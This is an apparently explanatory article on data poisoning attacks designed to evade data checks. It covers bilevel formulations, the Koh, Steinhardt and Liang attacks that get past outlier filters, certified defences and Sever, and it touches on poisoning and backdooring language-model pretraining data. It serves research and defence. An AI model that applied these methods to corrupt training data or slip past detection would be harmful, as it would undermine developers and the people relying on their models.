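# Data poisoning attacks designed to evade detection

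## How training data is poisoned and how it is checked

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters some of the training examples so that the model makes the errors the attacker intends. The victim is whoever trains a model on this data. Each added or altered example is a poison, and the number or share of training examples the attacker can control is the poison budget. Careful victims inspect their data, so an attacker often needs poisons that change the model but look normal. Meeting one of these requirements tends to make the other harder to meet, and much of the research is about how far an attacker can meet both.

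### How examples shape a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Written $f_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for all the parameters together, it takes an input $x$, such as the text of an email, and returns a prediction. Each training example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the answer the model should give. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss over all $n$ examples:

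$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training programs usually approach that minimum by gradient descent. The program starts from arbitrary parameters, calculates which small change would reduce the loss on a batch of examples, makes that change, and repeats this many times. Each example adds its own term to the loss, regardless of who supplied it.

Suppose a model is a single number and its loss is the total squared distance to the reported values, so the best fit is their average. If 99 people report values that average 10 and an attacker reports 1,010, the fitted number is 20. If the victim rejects anything above 20, the attacker can do no better than report exactly 20, which raises the average only to 10.1. To raise it to 11, the attacker would need to supply ten of the hundred values. The check therefore increases the amount of poisoned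 data the attacker needs, even though it never identifies the attacker. Large models have millions of parameters or more, which gives an attacker many more ways to shift the model, including some that no check measures.

Outsiders often have the opportunity to poison training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that text aimed at the comment section of a crawled web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a language model's training data, after allowing for pages without comments, text extraction and quality filters. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned comments in the data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

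### What the attacker decides and knows

The attacker must decide which examples to corrupt, what the corrupted model should do (the poisoning objective), and how to craft each poison. Attackers often choose the examples at random. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for instance, the attacker randomly selects a fraction $\rho$ of the training images and replaces each selected pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with an altered image and a label $t$ that the attacker chooses. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide crafting methods into those that change only the label, those that change only the input, and those that change both or invent whole examples.

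How well an attacker can make these decisions depends on what the attacker knows. In the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025), a "white-box" attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing, except perhaps the model's answers to queries, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. Suciu and colleagues proposed a finer scheme called FAIL, after its four parts: the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, the training instances, and the attacker's leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, draws on that scheme to define its attacker.

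An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a surrogate model on similar data and craft poisons against it that may also work on the victim's model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that this works better when the two models are about equally complex. The survey also notes that experimenters often assume, without saying so, that the attacker knows the exact target inputs. Some attacks are optimised and tested on the same inputs, so their success rates may not hold if, for example, the camera angle changes.

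Knowledge of the defence matters at least as much for stealth. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who has no access to a developer's data or code but can run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. A defence's success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that it would stop an adaptive one.

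### The attack as a two-level problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another, or a "bilevel" problem:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; A\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training on $D_c \cup D_p$, the clean data $D_c$ pooled with the set of poisons $D_p$. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, $D_c$ is the data left unaltered. Training produces the parameters $\hat\theta(D_p)$, which depend on the poisons. The left-hand part is the attacker's problem. $A$ scores how well the trained model meets the poisoning objective, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of poison sets within the poison budget and any limit on how visibly an example may change.

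An attacker can include a data check, meaning any step that removes or flags suspicious training examples, in this formula in two ways. The attacker can restrict $\mathcal{C}$ to poisons that pass the check, or restrict the victim's sum to examples that pass it. The second is more accurate when whether one example passes depends on the others. For example, an attacker who can shift the average of the data can also change which examples count as far from average.

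The earliest attacks did not use the formula. NIST dates the first to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) separated tricks that get spam delivered from attacks that corrupt a filter's word statistics until it blocks legitimate mail. One attack of the latter kind, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in 2004, padded spam with common English words and cut a filter's precision (the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam) from 84% to 67% in one test. Graham-Cumming concluded that such attacks were real but either impractical or possible to defeat. In 2008, however, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported a more damaging attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. With 101 attack emails full of dictionary words, about 1% of the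 training messages, they made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. The attack was easy to notice, since 204 such emails held more than six times as many words as the original data. Gradient-based crafting followed in 2012, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin.

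Their procedure is an instance of the two-level problem in which the score $A$ is the classifier's loss on a separate validation set. The attacker copies an image of one handwritten digit, labels it as another digit, and calculates how a slight change in each pixel would move the boundary. This calculation uses the mathematical conditions that define the best boundary, and it is valid as long as the change is small enough that the same training points still determine the boundary. The attacker moves the image a short step in the most damaging direction, updates the classifier, and repeats until the gains become negligible. With 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. For the simplest version of the classifier, the damage kept growing as the poisoned image moved further from the data, as in the averaging example above, so Biggio and colleagues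 had to confine it to a bounded region. They also assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training data. They acknowledged that this was generally unrealistic and suggested that an attacker could use a surrogate dataset in practice.

Neural networks are much harder to attack in this way. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that early methods required an exact solution to the inner problem, but training a network gives only an approximate one. The computation needed for the exact gradient also grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced an approximation that traces the effect of a poison backwards through the steps of training. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), that technique failed on deep networks, but a different approximation succeeded even when the victim trained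 from scratch. The amount of computation remains an obstacle, and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) deals with an attack that replaces the two-level problem with a heuristic. The full formulation is still used for simpler models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies it to a standard classifier. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changes the recorded outcomes in a regression dataset, within a fixed total budget, to raise the model's loss on untouched validation data.

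### Objectives and labels

The kind of attack depends on $A$. In an indiscriminate attack, $A$ is the average loss on ordinary inputs, and the attacker wants the model to perform badly in general. NIST notes that victims can usually detect the result from standard performance measures, because accuracy drops. By then they may have spent a lot of money on training.

In a targeted attack, $A$ rewards a wrong answer on one or a few chosen inputs, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign, while the model still handles everything else correctly. In a backdoor attack, $A$ rewards the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The planted behaviour appears only when the trigger is present, so the attacker must both poison the training data and get the trigger into an input after training. A test on ordinary data normally won't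 reveal either attack.

The remaining objective is induced bias, where $A$ is a gap between groups of people, such as a difference in error rates or in the share of favourable decisions. Zhao and colleagues call attacks with this objective fairness attacks and describe one that widened such gaps without lowering overall accuracy. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies text summarisation models rather than classifiers, includes poisons that introduce demographic skew by changing how people are described.

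A dirty-label poison, such as the relabelled digit of 2012, has a wrong label. A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human reviewer, so the attacker can manipulate only the input. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the visibility of label changes and the attacker's goal as independent dimensions. NIST observes that an attacker who controls labels needs only a few examples with the desired wrong label for a targeted attack. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisons, but they fit the more realistic situation in which someone else labels the data. For example, an attacker can submit files to a malware database, and antivirus software will then label them. The earlier SpamBayes attack also relied on correct labels, because the attack emails were spam and any honest user would have marked them as such.

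### Poisons and adversarial examples

Poisons are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training so that a finished model misjudges them. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes the parameters $\theta$ as given and looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises $\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$. A poisoner changes $\theta$ by altering the training data. *MetaPoison* points out that plain poisoning therefore requires no control over the inputs the model later receives. A backdoor attack alters both the training data and later inputs, to which the attacker adds a trigger.

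Data poisoning and adversarial examples use many of the same tools. To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes how changes to each pixel affect the model's loss, then adjusts the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. A poisoner can use the same procedure on a training image for a different goal, such as moving the image close to a chosen target in feature space. Feature space consists of the numerical representations a model computes for its inputs, with similar inputs near one another. Small pixel changes can move an image a long way in this space, which is a main reason clean-label poisons are possible.

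*Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites a finding by Fowl and colleagues that adversarial examples with their original labels are strong poisons when used as training data. A plausible explanation is that a picture of a dog, altered until a surrogate model classifies it as a cat, contains faint patterns that networks associate with cats. Training on it under the label "dog" would then teach the victim's model to associate those patterns with dogs.

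### Data checks and their error rates

Most data checks are based on the premise that poisoned data must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect. They vary in where they look for the difference.

- Distance checks measure how far an example lies from the typical examples of its class and remove the most remote.
- Loss checks fit a model and remove examples that it fits unusually badly. A related check by Nelson and colleagues trains with and without each email and rejects those that noticeably reduce accuracy.
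- Nearest-neighbour checks compare an example's label with the labels of the examples most similar to it.
- Feature-space checks look inside a trained network for a group of examples that cluster apart from their class or share an unusual direction.
- Label review asks a person, or another model, whether the label fits the input. Clean-label poisons pass it by design.
- Provenance checks record where an example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They help least where the source was open to strangers from the start.

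A check can miss poisoned data that differs from clean data if it doesn't measure the property that differs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined five attacks on models trained on images with captions. It tested a check that scored how well each caption matched its image, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs. The check caught at most 13% of the poisoned pairs in any attack.

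Those two percentages are the standard measures of a filter's performance. The true positive rate is the share of poisons it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for suspicion generally raises both.

Poisons are usually rare, so even a filter with good detection rates can flag mostly clean items. For example, suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 items contains 250 poisons, and a filter catches 90% of poisons and wrongly flags 1% of clean items. The filter removes 225 poisons and about 10,000 clean items, leaving 25 poisons in the data. A person reviewing the flagged items would find about 44 clean ones for every poison.

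Whether 25 are enough depends on the attack. Li and colleagues' TraceGuard filter for image-and-text data removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples across 19 attack configurations. In one configuration, it removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted) rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of that attack, the researchers deleted only the poisons the filter detected, and the success rate was still 79%. Deleting every poison brought it below 2%.

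The rates also vary with the data. When Li and colleagues varied the share of poisons in another attack, BadCLIP++, the filter missed them at all four non-zero shares tested below 5%. The 250 poisons in the example above make up 0.025% of the data. On data with no poisons, the filter discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source collections and 20% of those in a mixed one.

An attacker who knows the filter can reduce the share of poisons it catches, though how much this weakens the attack varies. Li and colleagues adapted both the images and the wording of BadCLIP++, which reduced the share caught to 1%, but the adapted attack succeeded only 8% of the time with no filter in place, down from 87%. In a different attack, which uses text as its trigger, rotating between two alternative phrasings cut the share caught to 13%. After filtering, that attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared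 with less than 2% for the unadapted version.

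## Spam and review classifiers protected by outlier filters

BadCLIP++ lost most of its effect when adapted to a filter, but an attack can adapt and lose much less. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks around the victim's filters from the start. Their main targets were two linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and choose between two classes by the sign of the total. One separated spam from legitimate mail in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, and the other separated positive from negative film reviews on the website IMDB. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of five common filters the victim used.

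The attacks were indiscriminate. The attacker could add examples but not alter existing ones, and chose both the features and the label of each poisoned example. A 3% budget allowed about 124 poisoned emails for Enron's 4,137 training examples and 750 poisoned reviews for IMDB's 25,000. The victim fitted a filter to the combined clean and poisoned data, removed the 5% of each class with the most suspicious scores, and trained on the rest. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which filter the victim would choose. Koh and colleagues therefore ran each attack against every filter separately and judged it by the lowest test error it caused across the filters. They assumed the attacker knew this much because they wanted defences that would hold against a well-informed opponent.

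The victim's classifier was a support vector machine, which minimises the "hinge loss":

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x\big)$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\theta^\top x$ is the weighted total. An example well on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss, and the loss grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side. Training also adds a regularisation penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

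If the victim could directly minimise the number of training mistakes, an attacker with a share $\epsilon$ of the data could add at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the training error, or about 3 percentage points here. But finding the model with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, so victims minimise a substitute such as the hinge loss. Because this loss has no upper limit, a single poisoned email far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can count for as much as many ordinary emails.

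### The five filters

Each filter scores every example and removes those with the highest scores. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the centroids (averages) of the two classes, and $\mu_y$ is the centroid of the example's own class.

| Filter | Score of an example $(x, y)$ | Examples with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$ | Far from the class centroid in any direction |
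| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert$ | Far from the class centroid along the line joining the two centroids |
| Loss | $\ell(\theta_0; x, y)$, where $\theta_0$ comes from training on all the data | Badly fitted by a model trained without a filter |
| Low-rank projection | $\lVert (I - VV^\top)x \rVert$, where the columns of $V$ are the data's main directions | Largely outside those main directions |
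| k-nearest neighbours | Distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 5$ | Isolated from other examples |

In the Enron data, $x$ lists how often each of 5,116 words appears in an email. Repeating a rare word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail increases an email's distance under the centroid filter but not under the slab filter. For the low-rank filter, Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to capture 95% of the data's total squared size.

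### Clustered poisons

Some outlier scores depend heavily on a few nearby examples, so an attacker can lower them by placing poisons close together. Suppose a filter scores each example by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, and 200 clean examples of one class lie on a line between −1 and 1. If the attacker adds a single poison at 10, its score is at least 9 and the filter removes it. If the attacker adds six copies at 10 instead, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, so its score is zero, the lowest possible.

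The centroid filter would still catch all six copies. They shift the class average only to about 0.29, so they lie 9.7 away from it, while every clean example lies within 1.3. A filter that removes the most distant 5% of the class removes ten examples, including all six copies.

Clustering also helps the attacker evade the loss and low-rank filters, because both are fitted to the combined clean and poisoned data before they score it. Fitting a whole cluster lowers the total loss more than fitting one isolated example, so clustered poisons tend to end up with low loss. The main directions of the data are also more likely to include one that points towards a cluster. A victim could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy and keep the cluster tight.

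Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisons need not weaken an attack on common linear models. Their theorem applies when the victim trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression on the examples that pass a fixed filter. For each label, the set of inputs that pass must be convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two passing inputs also passes. Under these conditions, if a set of poisons makes the victim learn parameters $\hat\theta$, then a set no larger, with only two distinct poisons, one for each label, produces the same $\hat\theta$. The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies of each poison, so in practice the match may be approximate.

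The argument is simplest for the support vector machine. At the trained parameters, the gradients of the losses and the regularisation penalty sum to zero. A poison whose loss is above zero contributes $-yx$ to this sum, and one whose margin exceeds 1 contributes nothing. The next step is to replace each of the $m$ contributing poisons labelled $+1$ with their average $\bar x$.

- The average passes the filter, because the set of passing inputs is convex.
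- It still has a loss above zero, because its weighted total is the average of theirs.
- The $m$ copies contribute $-m\bar x$, which is exactly what the original poisons contributed.

The gradients therefore still sum to zero at $\hat\theta$. The regularised loss has only one minimum, so the victim learns the same parameters as before. Repeating this for the label $-1$ leaves two distinct poisoned points.

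The set of points that pass is convex for the centroid, slab, loss and low-rank filters. It is not convex for the nearest-neighbour filter, but copies pass that filter anyway. The assumption that the filter stays fixed is less realistic, because the victim fits the filter to data that changes when the poisons are replaced. Koh and colleagues argue that this change usually makes a cluster of poisons look more normal. For support vector machines with $k$ classes, they proved that $k(k-1)$ distinct poisons are enough.

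### The filter as a constraint

The centroid and slab filters depend on class averages, which a small cluster barely moves. Koh and colleagues attacked these filters using the two-level formulation of poisoning, with the attacker restricted to poisons that pass them. To simplify the problem, they measured success by the loss on the test set instead of the number of mistakes, because the loss changes smoothly as a poison moves. They also assumed that the filter removes no clean examples.

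Which points pass the filter depends partly on the poisons, so the attacker can alternate between optimising the poisons against the current filter and refitting the filter to the poisoned data. Refitting makes little difference at a poisoning budget of 3%. On Enron, an attacker who fitted the filter once, to the clean data alone, caused a test error only a few percentage points lower than one who kept refitting it.

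Word counts must be whole numbers, which creates a further difficulty. If the optimisation gives a word a count of 0.3, the attacker can round it to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. This preserves the average count but increases the expected squared distance from the centroid, because the square of 0.3 is 0.09, while the average square after rounding is 0.3. Over thousands of words, the difference can push a poisoned example beyond the centroid filter's threshold. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the expected squared distance after rounding, which increased the error their attack caused on Enron by a few percentage points.

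### Three ways to approximate the attack

Even with a fixed filter, the two-level problem is too hard to solve exactly. Koh and colleagues developed three approximations.

**The influence attack** moves the poisons step by step in the direction that raises the test loss, like the 2012 attack on support vector machines. It estimates that direction with the formula

$$\nabla_{p} L = -\,g^\top H^{-1} M$$

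Here $L$ is the test loss, $p$ is the features of one poison, and the matrix $M$ describes how the gradient of that poison's loss changes with $p$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts that change into a shift in the trained parameters. Multiplying by $g$, the gradient of the test loss, converts the shift into a change in test loss. After each step, the attacker moves any poison that would fail the filter to the nearest point that passes.

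The estimate holds only for small moves, and the procedure can stop at a local optimum. The procedure also needs a smoothed hinge loss, because the second derivative of the ordinary hinge loss is zero almost everywhere. By the two-point theorem, the attacker has to move only two poisoned points, but each step still takes a lot of computation.

**The KKT attack** avoids most of this work by choosing the outcome first. The attacker picks "decoy parameters" $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$, a bad model that the victim should end up with, and then looks for poisons that make training produce it. The name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe what must be true at a minimum. Here the condition is that the gradients cancel:

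$$G_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{\text{decoy}}) + G_{\text{poison}}(\theta_{\text{decoy}}) = 0$$

$G_{\text{clean}}$ is the sum of the gradients of the clean examples and the regularisation penalty, and $G_{\text{poison}}$ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. Once the attacker has fixed the decoy parameters, $G_{\text{clean}}$ is constant, and the attacker looks for two poisons that pass the filter and whose gradients cancel it as nearly as possible. For a support vector machine, standard software solves this quickly for any split of the poison budget between the two labels, and the attacker tries several splits.

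The choice of decoy matters, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also notes. A useful decoy misclassifies many test examples but still fits the clean data fairly well, since a small fraction of poisoned data can't make the victim learn a model that fits most of the data badly. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues trained models on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples. They varied which examples they copied and how often, which gave 48 candidates for Enron and 18 for IMDB, and kept the one that led to the strongest attack. Attacks sometimes did more damage when they aimed for a decoy they couldn't reach than when they exactly reached a less harmful one.

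**The min-max attack** builds on a method that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) introduced in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. It replaces the test loss with the loss on the pooled training data. The victim then minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises, which turns the two-level problem into a simpler one:

$$\min_\theta \big[\, C(\theta) + \epsilon\, W(\theta) \,\big]$$

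Here $C(\theta)$ is the average loss on the clean examples, $W(\theta)$ is the highest loss of any example that passes the filter, and $\epsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. The attacker repeatedly finds the passing example with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poisons, and updates the model. The substitution makes sense only if test and training data come from the same source, so the method suits indiscriminate attacks but not targeted ones.

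In the 2017 version, the pooled loss can be high simply because the model fits the poisons badly, in which case the test error hardly changes and the loss filter removes the poisons. Koh and colleagues therefore also required every poison to have low loss under the decoy parameters. This steers training towards those parameters, and if the model reaches them, the poisons have low loss.

### Results on four datasets

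| Attack, with 3% poison | Enron test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | IMDB test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 3% | – | 12% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

All three attacks in the table used a filter fitted once to the clean data. The influence attack reached about 21% on Enron when the attacker refitted the filter during the attack. The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack ran on a graphics processor. The min-max attack also worked with more than two classes, raising the error of a classifier for all ten handwritten digits from 7.5% to 13.7%.

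Earlier attacks did much worse against the same filters. The gradient attack without clustering and the other improvements never pushed the Enron error above 10%, even with its poisons moved back into the passing set. It adjusted each poison separately, which left the poisons scattered and easier to detect. The min-max attack without decoy parameters reached only 10.0% error against the loss filter, even with the improved rounding. An attack that could only flip the labels of real emails raised the error by just 2 percentage points, although it faced only the centroid filter. Attackers therefore appear to need control over the features when the victim filters the data.

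The filters also differed in usefulness. Without the centroid filter, an attacker could place poisons arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The low-rank and nearest-neighbour filters contributed almost nothing.

Removing 5% of each class favoured the attacker on Enron. About 30% of the training emails, or roughly 1,240, are spam. The influence attack puts more poisons in the smaller class, so about 87 of its 124 poisons were labelled spam. Removing 5% of that class removes about 66 emails, so even a filter that ranked every poison as more suspicious than any real email would have left around 20 poisons in the data.

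The results also provide little evidence of how well the attacks would work against human reviewers. The attacks produced word counts that may not correspond to any grammatical email or review, and a person reading the text might label it differently. In practice, the sender often can't choose the label.

Koh and colleagues also tried the influence attack on two image datasets. It raised the error from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, which contains pictures of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten ones and sevens.

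### Why some datasets resist

Steinhardt and colleagues also used the min-max formula in 2017 to bound the damage from poisoning. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2 under that model. If the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the model's total loss is at most $0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. The victim trains a model to minimise this total, so its total loss is also at most 0.08, whichever poisons the attacker gets past the filter. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the victim's model misclassifies at most 8% of the clean training data.

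Such a guarantee, or certificate, covers every possible attack within the budget, including those no one has thought of yet. It has conditions, however. The loss must be convex, the training loss must be close to the test loss, and the filter must not discard clean examples that the model needs. Calculating the certificate also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage. (Other certificates, which come from letting separately trained models vote, work differently.)

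They first assumed that the victim knew the true class centroids and combined the centroid and slab filters. With 30% poison, ten times the later budget, they certified a maximum error of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of their attacks pushed either error above 4%. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The IMDB data has 89,527 features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and its two class centroids lie close together, so an attacker can move a poisoned point in many ways without the filters removing it.

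Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) quantified this explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They measured the distance between the two classes in the direction the classifier uses, relative to the spread of the classes and to the range where poison points could be placed. With 3% poison and no filter, the best attack they tried added 2.4 percentage points of error on MNIST-1-7, where the distance between the classes was 23% of that range, and 31.9 points on Enron, where it was 1%.

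A classifier's error before poisoning did not reliably predict its vulnerability. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, which cut the initial error to 0.2%, but poisoning still added 33 percentage points. On the census dataset Adult, the initial error was 21.5% and poisoning added only 3.2 points. These comparisons are correlations, but theory for a simple case supports them. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions on a line, Suya and colleagues showed that the optimal attack is weaker when the classes are further apart relative to their spread and when the range where poisons can be placed is smaller. The optimal attack places poisons only at the two ends of that range, which agrees with the two-point theorem.

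Outlier filters help mainly by narrowing the range in which an attacker can place poisoned points. When Suya and colleagues applied the centroid and slab filters to the Enron spam dataset, the distance between the classes rose from 1% to 11% of that range. The attacks still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without filters.

A real victim doesn't know the true centroids and has to estimate them from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues found that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were still safe with up to 5% poison, but with 30% the attacker could shift a centroid far enough to rotate the slab, so that poisons well outside the original limits passed the filter. The error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers victims who avoid this problem by building the filter from clean data that the attacker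 can't alter.

### How much the attacker has to know

Koh and colleagues kept the poisons they had designed for Enron but changed the victim's optimisation method, loss function or regularisation strength from what the attacker expected. In one test, the victim stopped after a single pass through the data, and in another it used logistic regression. All three attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which prevented much of the damage under these mismatches. That filter scores examples with a trained model, so an attacker who predicts the model wrongly also predicts the scores wrongly. Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers leave a wider safety margin against it.

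Koh and colleagues varied the regularisation strength $\lambda$ from a tenth of its usual value to ten times that value, and the error under the centroid filter generally rose with $\lambda$, even though keeping weights small limits the influence of any single example. At the lowest setting, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, though the min-max attack still caused 22%. The centroid filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so it removed the same poisons each time and only the training differed. Error probably rose because a strongly regularised model can't fit both the poisons and the clean data well, so it fits the clean data less well. The result also means that the attacks don't rely on overfitting, which stronger regularisation would reduce. Stronger regularisation did often help the loss filter catch more poisons.

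Later work suggests that the outcome depends on how the victim chooses $\lambda$. In the Enron experiments, Koh and colleagues set it using clean data, before any poisoning. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that treating it as a constant makes models look more vulnerable than they are. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that regularisation considerably reduces the damage when the victim chooses its strength after the poisoning, using a small trusted dataset. These results are compatible with Koh and colleagues' finding, because raising $\lambda$ can do harm if the victim doesn't check the result, and a trusted dataset lets the victim find a value that works.

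In all of Koh and colleagues' mismatch tests, the attacker knew the clean training data and the test set. Knowing the test set can make an attack look stronger than it is. When Suya and colleagues attacked Dogfish with 3% poison and no filter, the model misclassified 31.8% of the test images, which the attacker had seen, but only 6.5% of the clean training images. They concluded that the attack had overfitted to the test images because Dogfish has few images and many features. The same comparison would be useful on Enron, which has more features than training emails.

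### Later attacks and a stronger filter

The 2018 attacks were not the strongest possible. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) introduced an attack that provably approaches a chosen target model. It also calculated the minimum number of poisons any attack would need to reach the same model as the KKT attack. On MNIST-1-7, the KKT attack used far more than that minimum, which suggests that some of its poisons were unnecessary. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) dropped the strict limit and let the attacker trade damage against detectability.

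Koh and colleagues doubted that a better model of normal data would solve the problem. They argued that even a perfect model can't always stop an attacker from skewing a dataset's statistics with examples that each look plausible. The difficulty persists in language models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data. Koh and colleagues were more hopeful about training methods with provable robustness, and pointed to one that Steinhardt had just developed with five other researchers.

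That method is Sever, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) presented in *Sever*. It looks for groups of examples that pull the model in the same direction:

1. The victim trains a model and calculates each example's gradient, then subtracts the average gradient.
2. The victim finds the direction $v$ in which the remaining gradients vary most.
3. Each example gets the score $\big((\nabla \ell_i - \overline{\nabla \ell}) \cdot v\big)^2$, where $\nabla \ell_i$ is its gradient and $\overline{\nabla \ell}$ is the average.
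4. The victim removes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the process.

A small number of poisons can change the model only if their gradients are large and point the same way. Clustering the poisons lets them pass a nearest-neighbour filter, but it also aligns their gradients, which makes them easier for Sever to find.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron with poisons generated by Koh and colleagues' method. At 1% poison, the highest error under Sever was 7.34%, while the simpler defences had errors of 13.43% to 20.48%. Sever and the other filters removed the same number of examples, a limit that took the small spam class into account, so the difference came from how they scored examples.

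At 3% poison, Sever's highest error rose to 13.53%, though the error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, some poisons fitted the first model well, so they had no gradient and their scores did not look suspicious. Once Sever had removed other poisons and retrained, the model misclassified these poisons and their scores rose. The earlier tests had used two rounds of removal, and adding a third brought the error below 7.5% for all six attacks.

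In these tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the known share of poison to set the number of removals, although a real victim would have to guess that share. They tuned an attack against Sever in a regression task, where the error stayed fairly low, but on Enron they used attacks designed to pass the older filters, choosing the ones that hurt Sever most. Koh and colleagues proposed testing Sever against new attacks, since an attacker who knew about it could try to hide poisons until the last round of removal.

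## Regression models and the price of staying hidden

Koh and colleagues treated each spam filter as a hard limit on the poison. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the victim uses has no such limit to work within, and must decide how much damage to give up for a lower risk of detection. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and two co-authors controlled this trade-off with a single number, $\alpha$. They tested their attacks on models that predict quantities, such as the interest rate on a loan.

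Statisticians call this task regression. A linear regression model predicts $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ holds a weight for each feature and $b$ is a constant. The gap between the recorded number and the predicted one is called the residual, and training usually minimises the average squared residual, or mean squared error (MSE).

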